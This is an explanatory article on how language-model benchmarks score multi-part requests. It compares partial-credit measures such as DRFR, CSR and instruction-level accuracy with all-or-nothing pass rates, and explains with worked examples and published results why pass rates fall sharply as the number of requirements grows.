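# Partial-credit and all-or-nothing scoring of compound requests to language models

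## What is a compound request, and what are the two basic ways to score an answer to it?

A compound request is one message that asks a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for two or more things. Someone might paste in a letter and ask for a translation, a list of the dates it mentions and a draft reply. The model has to do each task and follow any conditions the person attached. It often meets only some of these requirements, so the evaluator must decide how to score a partly successful answer. Partial-credit scoring gives the answer a fractional score based on how many requirements it meets. All-or-nothing scoring passes the answer only if it meets every requirement.

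*Compound-QA* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) covers compound requests whose parts are all questions. It describes them as common in conversations with chatbots and in agent systems, where software breaks a large task into smaller instructions for a model. People can answer the questions one at a time, but a model may stay focused on the earlier context and overlook a question it has not yet answered. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* addresses this with a sample prompt that tells the model to break the user's query into sub-requests and confirm that each is complete. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for the company's current models, still suggests telling the model to account for every part of the request.

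A sub-request is one of the separate things that the message asks for, such as the translation or the list of dates. A condition specifies how to carry out a sub-request, such as in British English or in date order. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), which introduces a collection of real users' instructions called RealInstruct, similarly separates the user's task from the constraints on it. Users rarely list their constraints, so an evaluator has to extract them from prose before checking them. A requirement is anything in the request that the evaluator checks separately, whether a sub-request or a condition.

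Requests differ in when their requirements are given and whether they must be met in order. A compound request gives all its requirements in a single message, whereas *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads constraints over several turns of a conversation. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) separates requirements joined only by "and" from chains of tasks, in which one task follows another. For example, writing some reviews and then summarising them is a chain, because the reviews must exist before they can be summarised.

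### The hotel-review request

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test requests for comparing models) with 500 instructions, one of which will serve as a running example. The user wants ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number. After the reviews, the user wants a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and the key points.

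There are two sub-requests here, the reviews and the summary, and everything else is a condition on one or the other. Qin and colleagues turned the request into eight yes/no questions, five about the reviews and three about the summary. In short form:

1. Does the answer include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
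5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Is there a summary after the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does the summary capture the overall sentiment and key points?

A checklist is a list of yes/no questions, normally one per requirement, that an evaluator uses to judge an answer. For *INFOBENCH*, one subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert reviewed them until both agreed that the instruction sounded natural and that the questions were clear and could not be split further. Later benchmarks use a model for much of this work. *XIFBench* (2025) has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, take each requirement strictly from the instruction without inferring anything, make it indivisible, and phrase it as a yes/no question. *DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) adds that requirements should be independent, so that meeting one does not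 automatically meet another.

The hotel checklist does not strictly follow two of these rules. Question 2 covers both the number of reviews and the number of customers, so a strict editor would split it. Any answer that earns a yes on question 2 also earns one on question 1, because an answer with ten hotel reviews must contain hotel reviews. The checklist is still usable, but anyone reading a partial-credit score should know that somebody chose the number of questions.

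An example from Basta and Kaafar shows that the rule against inference matters just as much. A user asks a model to change a sentence from the first person to the third while keeping its meaning, and adds that the model may paraphrase or expand it to improve the prose. Their system extracts four requirements: third-person pronouns, the same meaning, some paraphrase or expansion, and better flow. GPT-4 changed the pronouns, kept the meaning and otherwise left the sentence alone, so it scored 2 out of 4. But the user had only permitted a paraphrase, and the checklist counted it as a requirement. Without that item, the same answer would have scored 2 out of 3.

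Human annotators can answer the questions, but they are slow and somewhat expensive, so evaluators widely use an LLM judge instead. An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer meets a requirement, or how good the answer is. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of judging. A judge working from a checklist receives the request, the list and the answer, and returns a yes or no for each item. A judge making an overall assessment receives the request and several answers, and either scores the quality of each or picks the better of two, but these results don't show which requirement failed.

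Some questions do not need an LLM judge. A short program can check that ten lines begin with "CUSTOMER" and the right number, and it will give the same result every time. But no simple program can check whether a summary captures the key points. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a small program to the LLM judge wherever code can verify a requirement exactly.

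### Two answers and two scores

Suppose we receive two answers. Answer A has ten correctly labelled one-sentence reviews, five from happy guests and five from unhappy ones, but no summary. Answer B has ten reviews and a good two-sentence summary, but one of the reviews is two sentences long instead of one.

Answer A gets a yes on questions 1 to 5 and a no on questions 6 to 8, because a missing summary also fails the questions about its length and content. Answer B gets a yes on every question except question 3. It fails that one because one of its ten reviews is long, and Qin and colleagues count even a small deviation as a failure. Their scale allows only yes or no, so a judge cannot answer "mostly".

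| | Requirements met | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (no summary) | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | Fail |
| Answer B (one review too long) | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | Fail |

The partial-credit score is the share satisfied: the fraction of requirements that the answer meets. For a single answer, the all-or-nothing score is just a pass or a fail. Over many requests it becomes the pass rate, the fraction of requests for which the model met every requirement. If A and B were a model's answers to two requests with eight requirements each, its share satisfied would be 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its pass rate would be zero. (Benchmarks differ in how they average the share satisfied over requests of different lengths, and *INFOBENCH* has its own formula, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio or DRFR.)

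Partial-credit scores also depend more than all-or-nothing scores on how the checklist divides the request. If question 2 is split into one question about reviews and another about customers, A's partial-credit score rises from 5/8 to 6/9 and B's rises from 7/8 to 8/9, even though the answers haven't changed. Both answers still fail under all-or-nothing scoring, and they would fail with any division of the checklist that covered the same requirements.

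Partial credit ranks B above A, which many people would probably accept. But this ranking assumes that each question counts the same, so that three failures about the summary outweigh one about the length of a review. Wen and colleagues avoid this assumption in their test of judges by recording a preference between two answers only if the better one meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. That rule doesn't rank A and B, because A lacks a summary but kept every review to one sentence, which B did not. A user who plans to load the reviews into software that accepts one sentence per customer, and can write the summary in a minute, might well prefer A.

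There is a reasonable case for each way of scoring. Qin and colleagues argue for breaking a request into pieces because human evaluators struggle to agree about an answer that does part of what the user wanted, and find narrow questions easier. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, acknowledges that a final pass or fail makes comparisons reproducible, but objects that it reveals little about partial progress. The argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that an answer can look finished and contain most of what the user wanted, yet still be unusable. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, gives the examples of a product comparison that leaves out one of the products and a travel itinerary without essential logistics.

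The choice of score changes the number that a benchmark reports, as the 75% and the zero above illustrate, and can change which model ranks higher. A model that always produces answers like B satisfies a higher share of requirements than one that produces a perfect answer half the time and an answer like A the other half (87.5% against 81.25%), but it has a lower pass rate (zero against 50%). Huang and colleagues saw some real agents swap ranks in a similar way between average score and pass rate, although a pass in their benchmark means clearing a high threshold rather than meeting every requirement. Developers also use scores like these as rewards in training, where a higher score makes a model more likely to produce similar answers. An all-or-nothing reward gives A and B the same zero, so it does not push the model from one towards the other, while a partial-credit reward favours B. *Checklists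 Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines an acceptable answer by the all-or-nothing standard, a yes on every item, but trains the model with partial credit, using a weighted average of the item scores.

### Failures of content, form and omission

A and B fail in different ways, but both failures appear on a checklist only as a "no". An omission is a sub-request that the answer does not address, such as the summary missing from A. In a failure of content, the answer addresses the sub-request, but what it provides is wrong or inadequate. An example is a summary reporting that every guest was delighted when five of them complained. In a failure of form, such as B's long review, the answer's length, layout or labelling breaks a condition, though the substance may be fine.

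Content and form need different standards. Basta and Kaafar have their judge accept any wording that conveys the required information, and small variations in structure if the result still does its job, but require numbers to be exact. If a user asks for the value 42, "approximately 42" meets a content requirement but fails a numerical one. The hotel request includes all three kinds of requirement, so a judge should allow some freedom in how the summary phrases the guests' complaints but insist on exactly ten reviews.

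Omission is harder to classify because many checklists have no separate category for it. In *INFOBENCH*, a "no" can mean that the answer handled a requirement badly or that it provided nothing relevant. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish the omission of sub-questions from a decline in response quality. A medical evaluation, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), makes a similar distinction in some of its scoring, which allows four verdicts on a criterion: met, partial, omission and error. The distinction matters in medicine because leaving out a drug and naming the wrong one carry different dangers.

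An answer with nine reviews instead of ten has addressed the sub-request for reviews but failed a condition on it, so it is not an omission in the sense used here. Huang and colleagues, however, would put the missing tenth review in the same class as an item that the agent never found. They also count an empty entry as a missing item, which is a useful rule under either classification. By that rule, an answer that ended with the heading "Summary" and nothing under it would have omitted the summary, as answer A did.

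## How do the main benchmarks calculate the two scores?

Most of the current formulas and names for the two scores come from four benchmarks published in 2023 and 2024: IFEval, FollowBench, INFOBENCH and CFBench. The models they tested are long out of date, so their results are useful mainly for showing how the arithmetic works.

All four benchmarks start by marking each requirement as met or not met. Suppose a benchmark has N requests and request i has mᵢ requirements. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the model's answer to request i meets requirement j, and 0 if not. For the hotel request, mᵢ is 8, and answer A, the one without a summary, has five 1s followed by three 0s. The benchmarks differ in how they combine these 1s and 0s into a single number.

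### The pass rate

IFEval, FollowBench and CFBench all report a pass rate, and their formulas are equivalent:

pass rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ rᵢⱼ

The symbol Πⱼ means "multiply all the verdicts for request i". The product is 1 if every verdict is 1, and 0 if any verdict is 0. Σᵢ means "add up the results for all the requests", and dividing that sum by N gives the fraction of requests that passed.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more "verifiable instructions", which are conditions that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. IFEval has 25 types of these instructions. It reports the pass rate as prompt-level accuracy, the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every verifiable instruction.

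*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds longer requests by adding constraints to shorter ones. One series asks for five films, then five Chinese films, then five Chinese films released before 1990. Requests range from one added constraint at level 1 to five at level 5. FollowBench reports the pass rate for each level, calling it the Hard Satisfaction Rate (HSR). It also reports a stricter measure, Consistent Satisfaction Levels, which counts how many levels in a row a model passes in full, starting from level 1. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-4, averaged 3.3 levels out of five.

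Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, collected 1,000 requests in Chinese, with an average of 4.24 constraints each. Their pass rate is the Instruction Satisfaction Rate (ISR). (They also have a third rate, which gives priority to the requirements that matter most to the user.)

*INFOBENCH*, by Qin and colleagues, is the only main benchmark that compares models by partial credit alone, although anyone with its yes/no verdicts could calculate a pass rate.

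### Pooled and per-request averages

For partial credit there are two formulas, and they can give quite different results. Qin and colleagues' Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR) pools the requirements of the whole benchmark:

DRFR = (Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ mᵢ)

The numerator is the number of requirements the model met across all requests, and the denominator is the total number of requirements in those requests. How the requirements are divided among the requests doesn't affect the result.

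CFBench's Constraint Satisfaction Rate (CSR) first works out the share satisfied for each request, and then averages those shares:

CSR = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ (1/mᵢ) × Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ]

The part in square brackets is the score for a single answer, such as the 62.5% for answer A. Every request counts equally in the average, however many requirements it has.

Suppose a benchmark has two requests, one with two requirements and one with eight. A first model meets 2 of 2 and 4 of 8. It has met 6 of the 10 requirements, so its DRFR is 60%. Its shares for the two requests are 100% and 50%, which average to a CSR of 75%. It has passed one of the two requests, so its pass rate is 50%. Now suppose a second model meets 1 of 2 and 8 of 8.

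| | Short request | Long request | DRFR | CSR | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Second model | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The two models have the same CSR and the same pass rate, but their DRFRs are 30 points apart because the long request has eight of the ten requirements and therefore 80% of the weight in DRFR. In general, DRFR averages the same per-request shares as CSR but weights each request by its number of requirements. The two scores are equal if all requests have the same number of requirements. Otherwise, DRFR is lower than CSR for a model that does worse on long requests, and higher for a model that does better on them.

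*INFOBENCH* shows that the choice can reorder real models. Its 500 instructions come with 2,250 yes/no questions. The Easy Set takes 252 instructions from earlier research and has 690 questions, or 2.74 per instruction. The Hard Set has 248 instructions written by Qin and colleagues and 1,560 questions, or 6.29 per instruction. The Hard Set therefore has about half of the instructions but 69% of the weight in the DRFR.

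Claude 2.1 was the only one of the six models in the main comparison to score higher on the Hard Set (87.9%) than on the Easy Set (82.9%), and it came third overall with 86.4%. If each set were weighted by its number of requests instead, Claude 2.1 would score about 85.4% and come fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B. This only approximates CFBench's method, because it still pools the requirements within each set, but it shows the direction of the change.

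In FollowBench the question does not arise within a level, because all the requests at a level have the same number of constraints. Its partial-credit score, the Soft Satisfaction Rate (SSR), is therefore both a pooled share and a per-request average:

SSR = (1/(N × n)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here n is the level, and N is the number of requests at that level. Level 1 requests have only one constraint, so SSR and HSR must be equal, as they are in the published results (84.7% on both for the GPT-4 version). Weighting matters again when Jiang and colleagues average the five levels to get an overall figure. They weight each level equally, which is closer to CFBench's approach. This gives the GPT-4 version an overall SSR of 77.2%, whereas weighting the levels by their number of constraints, as pooling would, gives about 75.6%.

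Both averages are valid. A pooled share estimates how likely the model is to meet a requirement picked at random from the benchmark, while a per-request average estimates what share of the requirements in a randomly picked request the model will meet, which is closer to what a user experiences.

Pooling also makes the score more sensitive to how the checklist's author divided the request. Splitting a question in two changes an answer's own share under either formula, as it did for answer A, but under DRFR it also gives the request more weight relative to every other request in the benchmark. However, averaging within requests makes one requirement in a two-part request count four times as much as one in an eight-part request. A developer who wants to know how often the model breaks length limits, for example, has little reason to weight the cases that way.

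### One quantity under several names

The scores' names can mislead, mainly because the benchmarks use the word "instruction" differently. In IFEval, an instruction is a single requirement, such as "use no commas", and the whole message is a prompt. CFBench calls the whole message an instruction and each requirement a constraint. So IFEval's instruction-level accuracy is a partial-credit score, while CFBench's Instruction Satisfaction Rate is an all-or-nothing score.

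| Benchmark | All-or-nothing score | Partial-credit score | How it averages partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues | Prompt-level accuracy | Instruction-level accuracy | Pooled |
| FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues | Hard Satisfaction Rate (HSR) | Soft Satisfaction Rate (SSR) | Same either way within a level |
| *INFOBENCH*, by Qin and colleagues | None | DRFR | Pooled |
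| CFBench, by Zhang and colleagues | Instruction Satisfaction Rate (ISR) | Constraint Satisfaction Rate (CSR) | Per request |
| *ComplexIF* | Task-level pass rate | Constraint-level pass rate | Pooled |

The term "pass rate" needs care too. *ComplexIF* uses it for both scores, and only the words "task-level" or "constraint-level" tell them apart.

Later papers differ in what they call the two scores. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) uses both HSR and SSR, applying them to programming tasks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) renames IFEval's prompt-level accuracy "Acc_ins" (for instruction) and its instruction-level accuracy "Acc_con" (for constraint). The new names match CFBench's usage, but readers who skip the definitions will probably mistake "Acc_ins" for IFEval's instruction-level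 score.

Readers can also easily lose track of how partial credit was averaged. Zhou and colleagues define instruction-level accuracy as the percentage of verifiable instructions that the model followed, which is a pooled share. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering how closely models follow instructions, explicitly states that it pools them too. But Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, describe instruction-level accuracy for IFEval as the proportion of constraints satisfied per instruction, which sounds more like CFBench's average. They describe their ComplexBench scores in the same words, although there a failed requirement also fails any others that depend on it. The ambiguity has a limited effect for IFEval, because Li and colleagues count no more than three constraints in any prompt. It could matter a great deal on a benchmark where some requests have one requirement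 and others have twenty.

A survey table in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists how each benchmark combines its verdicts. The entry for both IFEval and FollowBench is "Average", which doesn't specify which values were averaged or over what set.

Some papers combine the two kinds of score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, each in a strict and a loose version, and calls this the standard protocol. GPT-4 would get 81.3% on Zhou and colleagues' original figures. This average lies between the fraction of prompts that GPT-4 got completely right and the fraction of instructions it followed, so it measures neither fraction, and a rise in either could increase it.

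### Strict and loose verdicts

IFEval's strict and loose versions use the same formulas but differ in what earns a 1. Under the strict rule, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so an answer can fail for trivial reasons. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks become part of the text, which then no longer matches in a simple comparison.

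The loose rule therefore also checks edited versions of the answer. The three possible edits are removing the marks for bold and italics, removing the first line (in case it is something like "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (in case it is something like "Hope it helps."). The program tries every combination of these edits, which makes eight versions including the original. The verdict for a requirement is 1 if at least one of the eight versions meets it.

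Some bad answers pass under the loose score. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that is slightly too long may fit the word limit once the program has removed its first line. They therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Under the loose rule, a prompt can also count toward the pass rate when no single version of the answer meets all its requirements, because the program looks for a successful version separately for each requirement. Suppose a prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets and at most 100 words. The answer has 103 words, including a four-word title on its first line and two words on its last. The original version has the title, and the version without the first line has 99 words, so both requirements pass and so does the prompt. Yet no single version meets both, since removing the first line removes the title and removing only the last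 line leaves 101 words.

In the original results, the choice of unit made more difference than the choice of rule:

| | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 76.89% | 83.57% | 79.30% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 Small (2023) | 43.07% | 55.76% | 46.95% | 59.11% |

GPT-4 scored about two points higher under loose scoring than under strict scoring, and between six and seven points higher when scored by single instructions rather than whole prompts. For PaLM 2 Small, the differences were between three and four points and more than twelve points, respectively. An IFEval score reported without its scoring method could therefore easily differ by several points from another score for the same model, even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

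Verdicts can also have more than two values. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of LLM judges that reuses items from *INFOBENCH* and ComplexBench, has a third label, "partial", for a requirement that an answer meets incompletely. A partial-credit formula could score this label by setting rᵢⱼ to 0.5. Qin and colleagues' definition of DRFR formally allows any value from 0 to 1, although their checklists use only yes and no. But to calculate a pass rate, the evaluator has to decide whether "partial" counts as a pass or a failure.

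### Do experts agree more when they use a checklist?

Qin and colleagues tested their claim that people agree more easily on narrow questions. They had three experts in language technology judge five models' answers to 50 of their instructions, half from each set. The experts rated each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (excellent) before going through the same answers with the checklists, so that the detailed checking would not influence the ratings.

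The two methods produce numbers on different scales, so Qin and colleagues compared the rankings that the scores implied. For each instruction, they compared the models in pairs and recorded whether each expert scored the first model higher, the second higher, or both the same. They then measured agreement among the three experts with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no greater than chance would produce and 1 when it is complete.

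| | Easy Set (25) | Hard Set (25) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.284 |
| Checklist | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.532 |

On the scale that Qin and colleagues use, agreement rose from "fair" with the ratings to "moderate" with the checklists, a substantial improvement that still leaves plenty of disagreement. By their figures, the checklist raised agreement more on the Easy Set (by about 0.30) than on the Hard Set (by about 0.19), although they write that the advantage was clearest on the Hard Set.

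The sample is small, and the experts had already read and rated every answer before they used the checklists. This familiarity might have helped them agree. A stronger test would have had some experts start with the checklist.

The result is also narrower than the name DRFR suggests, because it supports using a checklist but gives no reason to prefer one way of adding it up. Qin and colleagues were comparing two answers to the same instruction, so they had to use the share of requirements satisfied for that one instruction. This left out the pooling across instructions that distinguishes DRFR from CSR. They also did not compare partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring, although both can be calculated from the same checklist and the experts' verdicts would have allowed a third row for agreement on which answers met every requirement.

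### Which score do recent benchmarks put first?

*INFOBENCH* led with partial credit in 2024. More recent benchmarks mostly lead with the pass rate, and some report nothing else.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides checklists for 1,645 conversations and reports only the percentage of each model's answers that meet every item. The share of items satisfied appears in the paper only as one possible reward for training. The benchmark has three categories (complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and standing instructions from the operator of the chatbot). The overall score is the plain mean of the three pass rates, so the 402 conversations in the smallest category count for as much as the 736 in the largest. GPT-5 scored 77.9% overall, and would have scored about 76.7% if every conversation had counted equally.

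Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, report both kinds of score, but never for the same model on the same data. ComplexConstraints is a public benchmark of 75 requests with 1,559 checklist items, or about 21 each, and its leaderboard shows only the fraction of requests for which a model met every item. In their experiments on training a small model, they instead report the fraction of items satisfied, averaged over requests as in CFBench, on a separate set of requests. They warn readers about the change. Without the warning, a reader might conclude that the small model, at 73.4% after training, had overtaken the leaderboard's top model, at 40.4%.

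*ComplexIF* uses the pass rate as its main score but gives the pooled share next to it for all 14 models. CFBench also reported both kinds of score in 2024, which is useful because they can rank models differently. DeepSeek-V3 satisfied a slightly higher share of constraints than GPT-4o (89.0% against 88.6%), but GPT-4o fully satisfied slightly more requests (65.3% against 64.8%).

Some evaluations run each request several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, normally gives a model three attempts at each question. Its main score is the fraction of attempts that meet every criterion, averaged over the questions. This score is called pass@1 because it estimates the chance that a single attempt will pass. The paper also gives a matching formula for partial credit, but it reports only pass@1 results,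 on the grounds that an answer with two of the three facts requested does not correctly answer the question.

*EverydayBench*, the benchmark of everyday online tasks, uses a compromise in which an agent passes a task if it earns at least 85% of the available score and no component falls below a minimum. This tolerates small faults, but the pass rate depends heavily on the cutoff. Over all runs, 31.7% pass at 85%, while 53.9% would pass at 75% and only 7.4% at 95%. The ranking of the agents changes much less between cutoffs of 75% and 90%. But an agent's rank can differ widely between pass rate and average score. Of the 19 agents on the main leaderboard, the one that combined the Qwen Code software with the model GPT-6 Sol came eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by average score.

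## Why does the pass rate fall so much faster than the share satisfied?

A model has more chances to fail a longer request, because missing one requirement means failing the whole request. It can therefore meet nearly all the requirements in a benchmark and still fail most of the requests.

### The product rule

Suppose a request has k requirements, and the model has a chance pⱼ of meeting requirement j. Its chance of meeting the first two is p₁ times its chance of meeting the second given that it has met the first. If failures are independent, success on the first makes no difference to the second, and the result is simply p₁ × p₂. The same reasoning extends to all k requirements:

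chance of passing = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A model that meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time therefore passes about 36% of such requests (0.95²⁰). Its expected share satisfied is 95% whether a request has two requirements or 200.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Pass rate with 2 | With 5 | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
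| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

On long requests, a small change in the share satisfied goes with a large change in the pass rate. If the model cuts its failure rate per requirement from 5% to 2.5%, its share satisfied rises by only 2.5 points, but its pass rate on requests with 20 requirements rises from 36% to 60%. To pass 90% of these requests, it would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

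The requirements in a real request are rarely equally hard, which lowers the product of their chances of being met. Two requirements with a 75% chance each give a pass rate of 56%. If one is certain to be met and the other has a 50% chance, the average chance is still 75%, but the pass rate is 50%.

### Clustered failures

Failures are often not independent. In the hotel-review request, an answer with no summary fails three of the eight questions at once. Suppose a model answers 100 requests of this kind. Three of the eight requirements fail in 20 answers each, and the other five never fail. The share satisfied is 92.5%, but the pass rate depends on how the 60 failures are distributed:

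| How the failures fall | Share satisfied | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three in the same 20 answers (the model forgets the summary) | 92.5% | 80% |
| Independently of each other | 92.5% | 51% |
| Each in a different answer (a long review here, a missing label there) | 92.5% | 40% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. There must be at least 20 failed answers, because each of the three requirements fails that often, and there cannot be more than 60, because there are only 60 failures. In general:

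max(0, 1 − Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)) ≤ pass rate ≤ the lowest pⱼ

The pass rate is at least 1 minus the summed failure rates, or zero if that is negative. With 20 requirements at 95% each, the failure rates add up to 100%, so the pass rate could be anything from 0 to 95%. The 36% from the product rule is one value in that range. The more the failures cluster in the same answers, the higher the pass rate for a given share satisfied.

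The upper limit also means that the pass rate cannot exceed the share satisfied when that share is averaged per request, as in CFBench. But it can exceed a pooled share such as DRFR, which matters when comparing real models. For example, a model that meets 1 of 1 requirements in one request and 0 of 9 in another has a pooled share of 10% and a pass rate of 50%.

### How well does the product rule fit real models?

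The most detailed test is in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, gives 15 models prompts with one to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. One sample prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checks every constraint, which avoids LLM judge errors that could increase with the number of constraints. A second program rejects combinations that no answer could satisfy.

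Programs that check answers also make mistakes. In a sample of answers that failed one type of constraint, a list in the right order, about 27% were correct but in a layout the program could not read. Programs can also pass answers that should fail. When a prompt asked for a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the answers that passed left them empty.

With one constraint, the two scores are the same, averaging 70.7% across all models. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the constraints but met all eight in 5.7% of prompts. With 12, they met 29.2% of the constraints and met all 12 in 1.4% of prompts.

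Vasileva explains the gap by arguing that failures are nearly independent, which would make the joint success rate close to the product of the separate rates. But 0.407 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, and the observed pass rate is about 75 times higher, so the pooled figures do not follow a simple product.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging very different models. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, met 80.2% of constraints at this length, which gives a predicted pass rate of 17%. For 13 of the others the same calculation gives less than 1%. Averaging the 15 predictions gives a much higher figure than applying the rule to the average model:

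| Method, at eight constraints | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Product rule applied to the pooled share | 0.08% |
| Product rule applied to each model, then averaged | 1.5% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Accounting for differences between models raises the predicted pass rate about twentyfold, but the observed rate is still nearly four times higher. Individual models also pass more often than the product rule predicts. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six constraints, which gives a predicted pass rate of 40%. It passed at least half of those prompts, since its pass rate first dropped below 50% at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of constraints in prompts with five, which gives a prediction of 33%, and it also passed at least half.

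The average pass rate is higher than the average success rate per constraint would suggest, probably in part because some prompts are much easier than others. Across the benchmark, the models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time but rarely hit an exact character count. A prompt with eight easy constraints therefore has a reasonable chance of passing, while one that includes the character count has almost none.

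An experiment with repeated attempts supports the same conclusion. Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try met every constraint. If the tries had been independent, the pass rate should have risen by 51 to 54 points at the most favourable length. It rose by only 22 to 24, even though the five answers were nearly always different, because the models tended to pass or fail the same prompts each time.

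The other likely cause is that a single mistake can break some constraints together. If a prompt asks for exactly five sentences whose first letters spell a word, an answer with six sentences fails both constraints. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraint types, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means they always coincide. The average was only 0.067, but it reached about 0.5 for a few pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer.

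An average correlation of 0.067 is small for one pair, but eight constraints make 28 pairs. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of clustered failures, gives a pass rate of about 0.5% for eight constraints if the share satisfied is 41% and every pair has that correlation. This is six times the product rule's figure. Most pairs can fairly be called "nearly independent", but assuming independence still gives a poor estimate of the pass rate on a long list.

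Vasileva also reports that pass rates at every length up to 11 constraints were higher than predicted by assuming that constraints are satisfied independently. The excess was about four points at eight constraints and largest, at 26 points, for prompts with a single constraint. The 26-point excess cannot be a real effect, because with one constraint the predicted pass rate should equal the observed rate. The predictions presumably used satisfaction rates averaged over prompts of all lengths, which are too low for short prompts. At eight constraints, that average is close to the average for prompts of that length, so the four-point excess is more credible.

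### Requirements get harder in company

The pass rate would fall with length even if each requirement stayed as easy as it was alone. In practice each one also becomes harder. In Vasileva's results, every added constraint reduced the average share satisfied to about 92% of its previous level:

share satisfied with k constraints ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

A curve fitted to prompts with one to eight constraints predicted the shares for prompts with nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 points. The average difficulty of the constraint types was about the same at every length, so harder types don't explain the results for longer prompts. The order of the constraints within a prompt made almost no difference.

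In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects more directly. Their ManyIFEval benchmark adds one to ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval. The instructions are chosen from 15 types so that they never conflict. The task stays the same as instructions are added, which isolates the effect of their number. A second benchmark, StyleMBPP, does the same for 500 programming problems with up to six coding-style rules.

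They then predicted each model's pass rate by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. They tried this with rates from prompts where the instruction appeared alone, and again with rates from prompts where it appeared alongside the others. They also fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical curve, that used nothing but the number of instructions. None of the tasks used for testing appeared in the data used for fitting. The average errors for six models, in percentage points, were:

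| Basis of the prediction | ManyIFEval, 5 instructions | ManyIFEval, 10 | StyleMBPP, 3 | StyleMBPP, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of rates measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Product of rates measured alongside others | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

So the product rule works well when the rates are measured for one model, on particular instructions and in prompts of the right length. It works badly with rates measured on single instructions, so it is a poor way for a developer to combine results from testing each rule separately. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their pass rates are out of date, but the comparison between methods does not depend on how good the models were.

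The regression could predict results for combinations of instructions absent from the data it was fitted to, which is useful because nobody can test every combination. It was less reliable for longer lists. Its error at ten instructions was three points when Harada and colleagues fitted it to prompts with up to nine instructions, but 15 points when they fitted it to prompts with no more than five.

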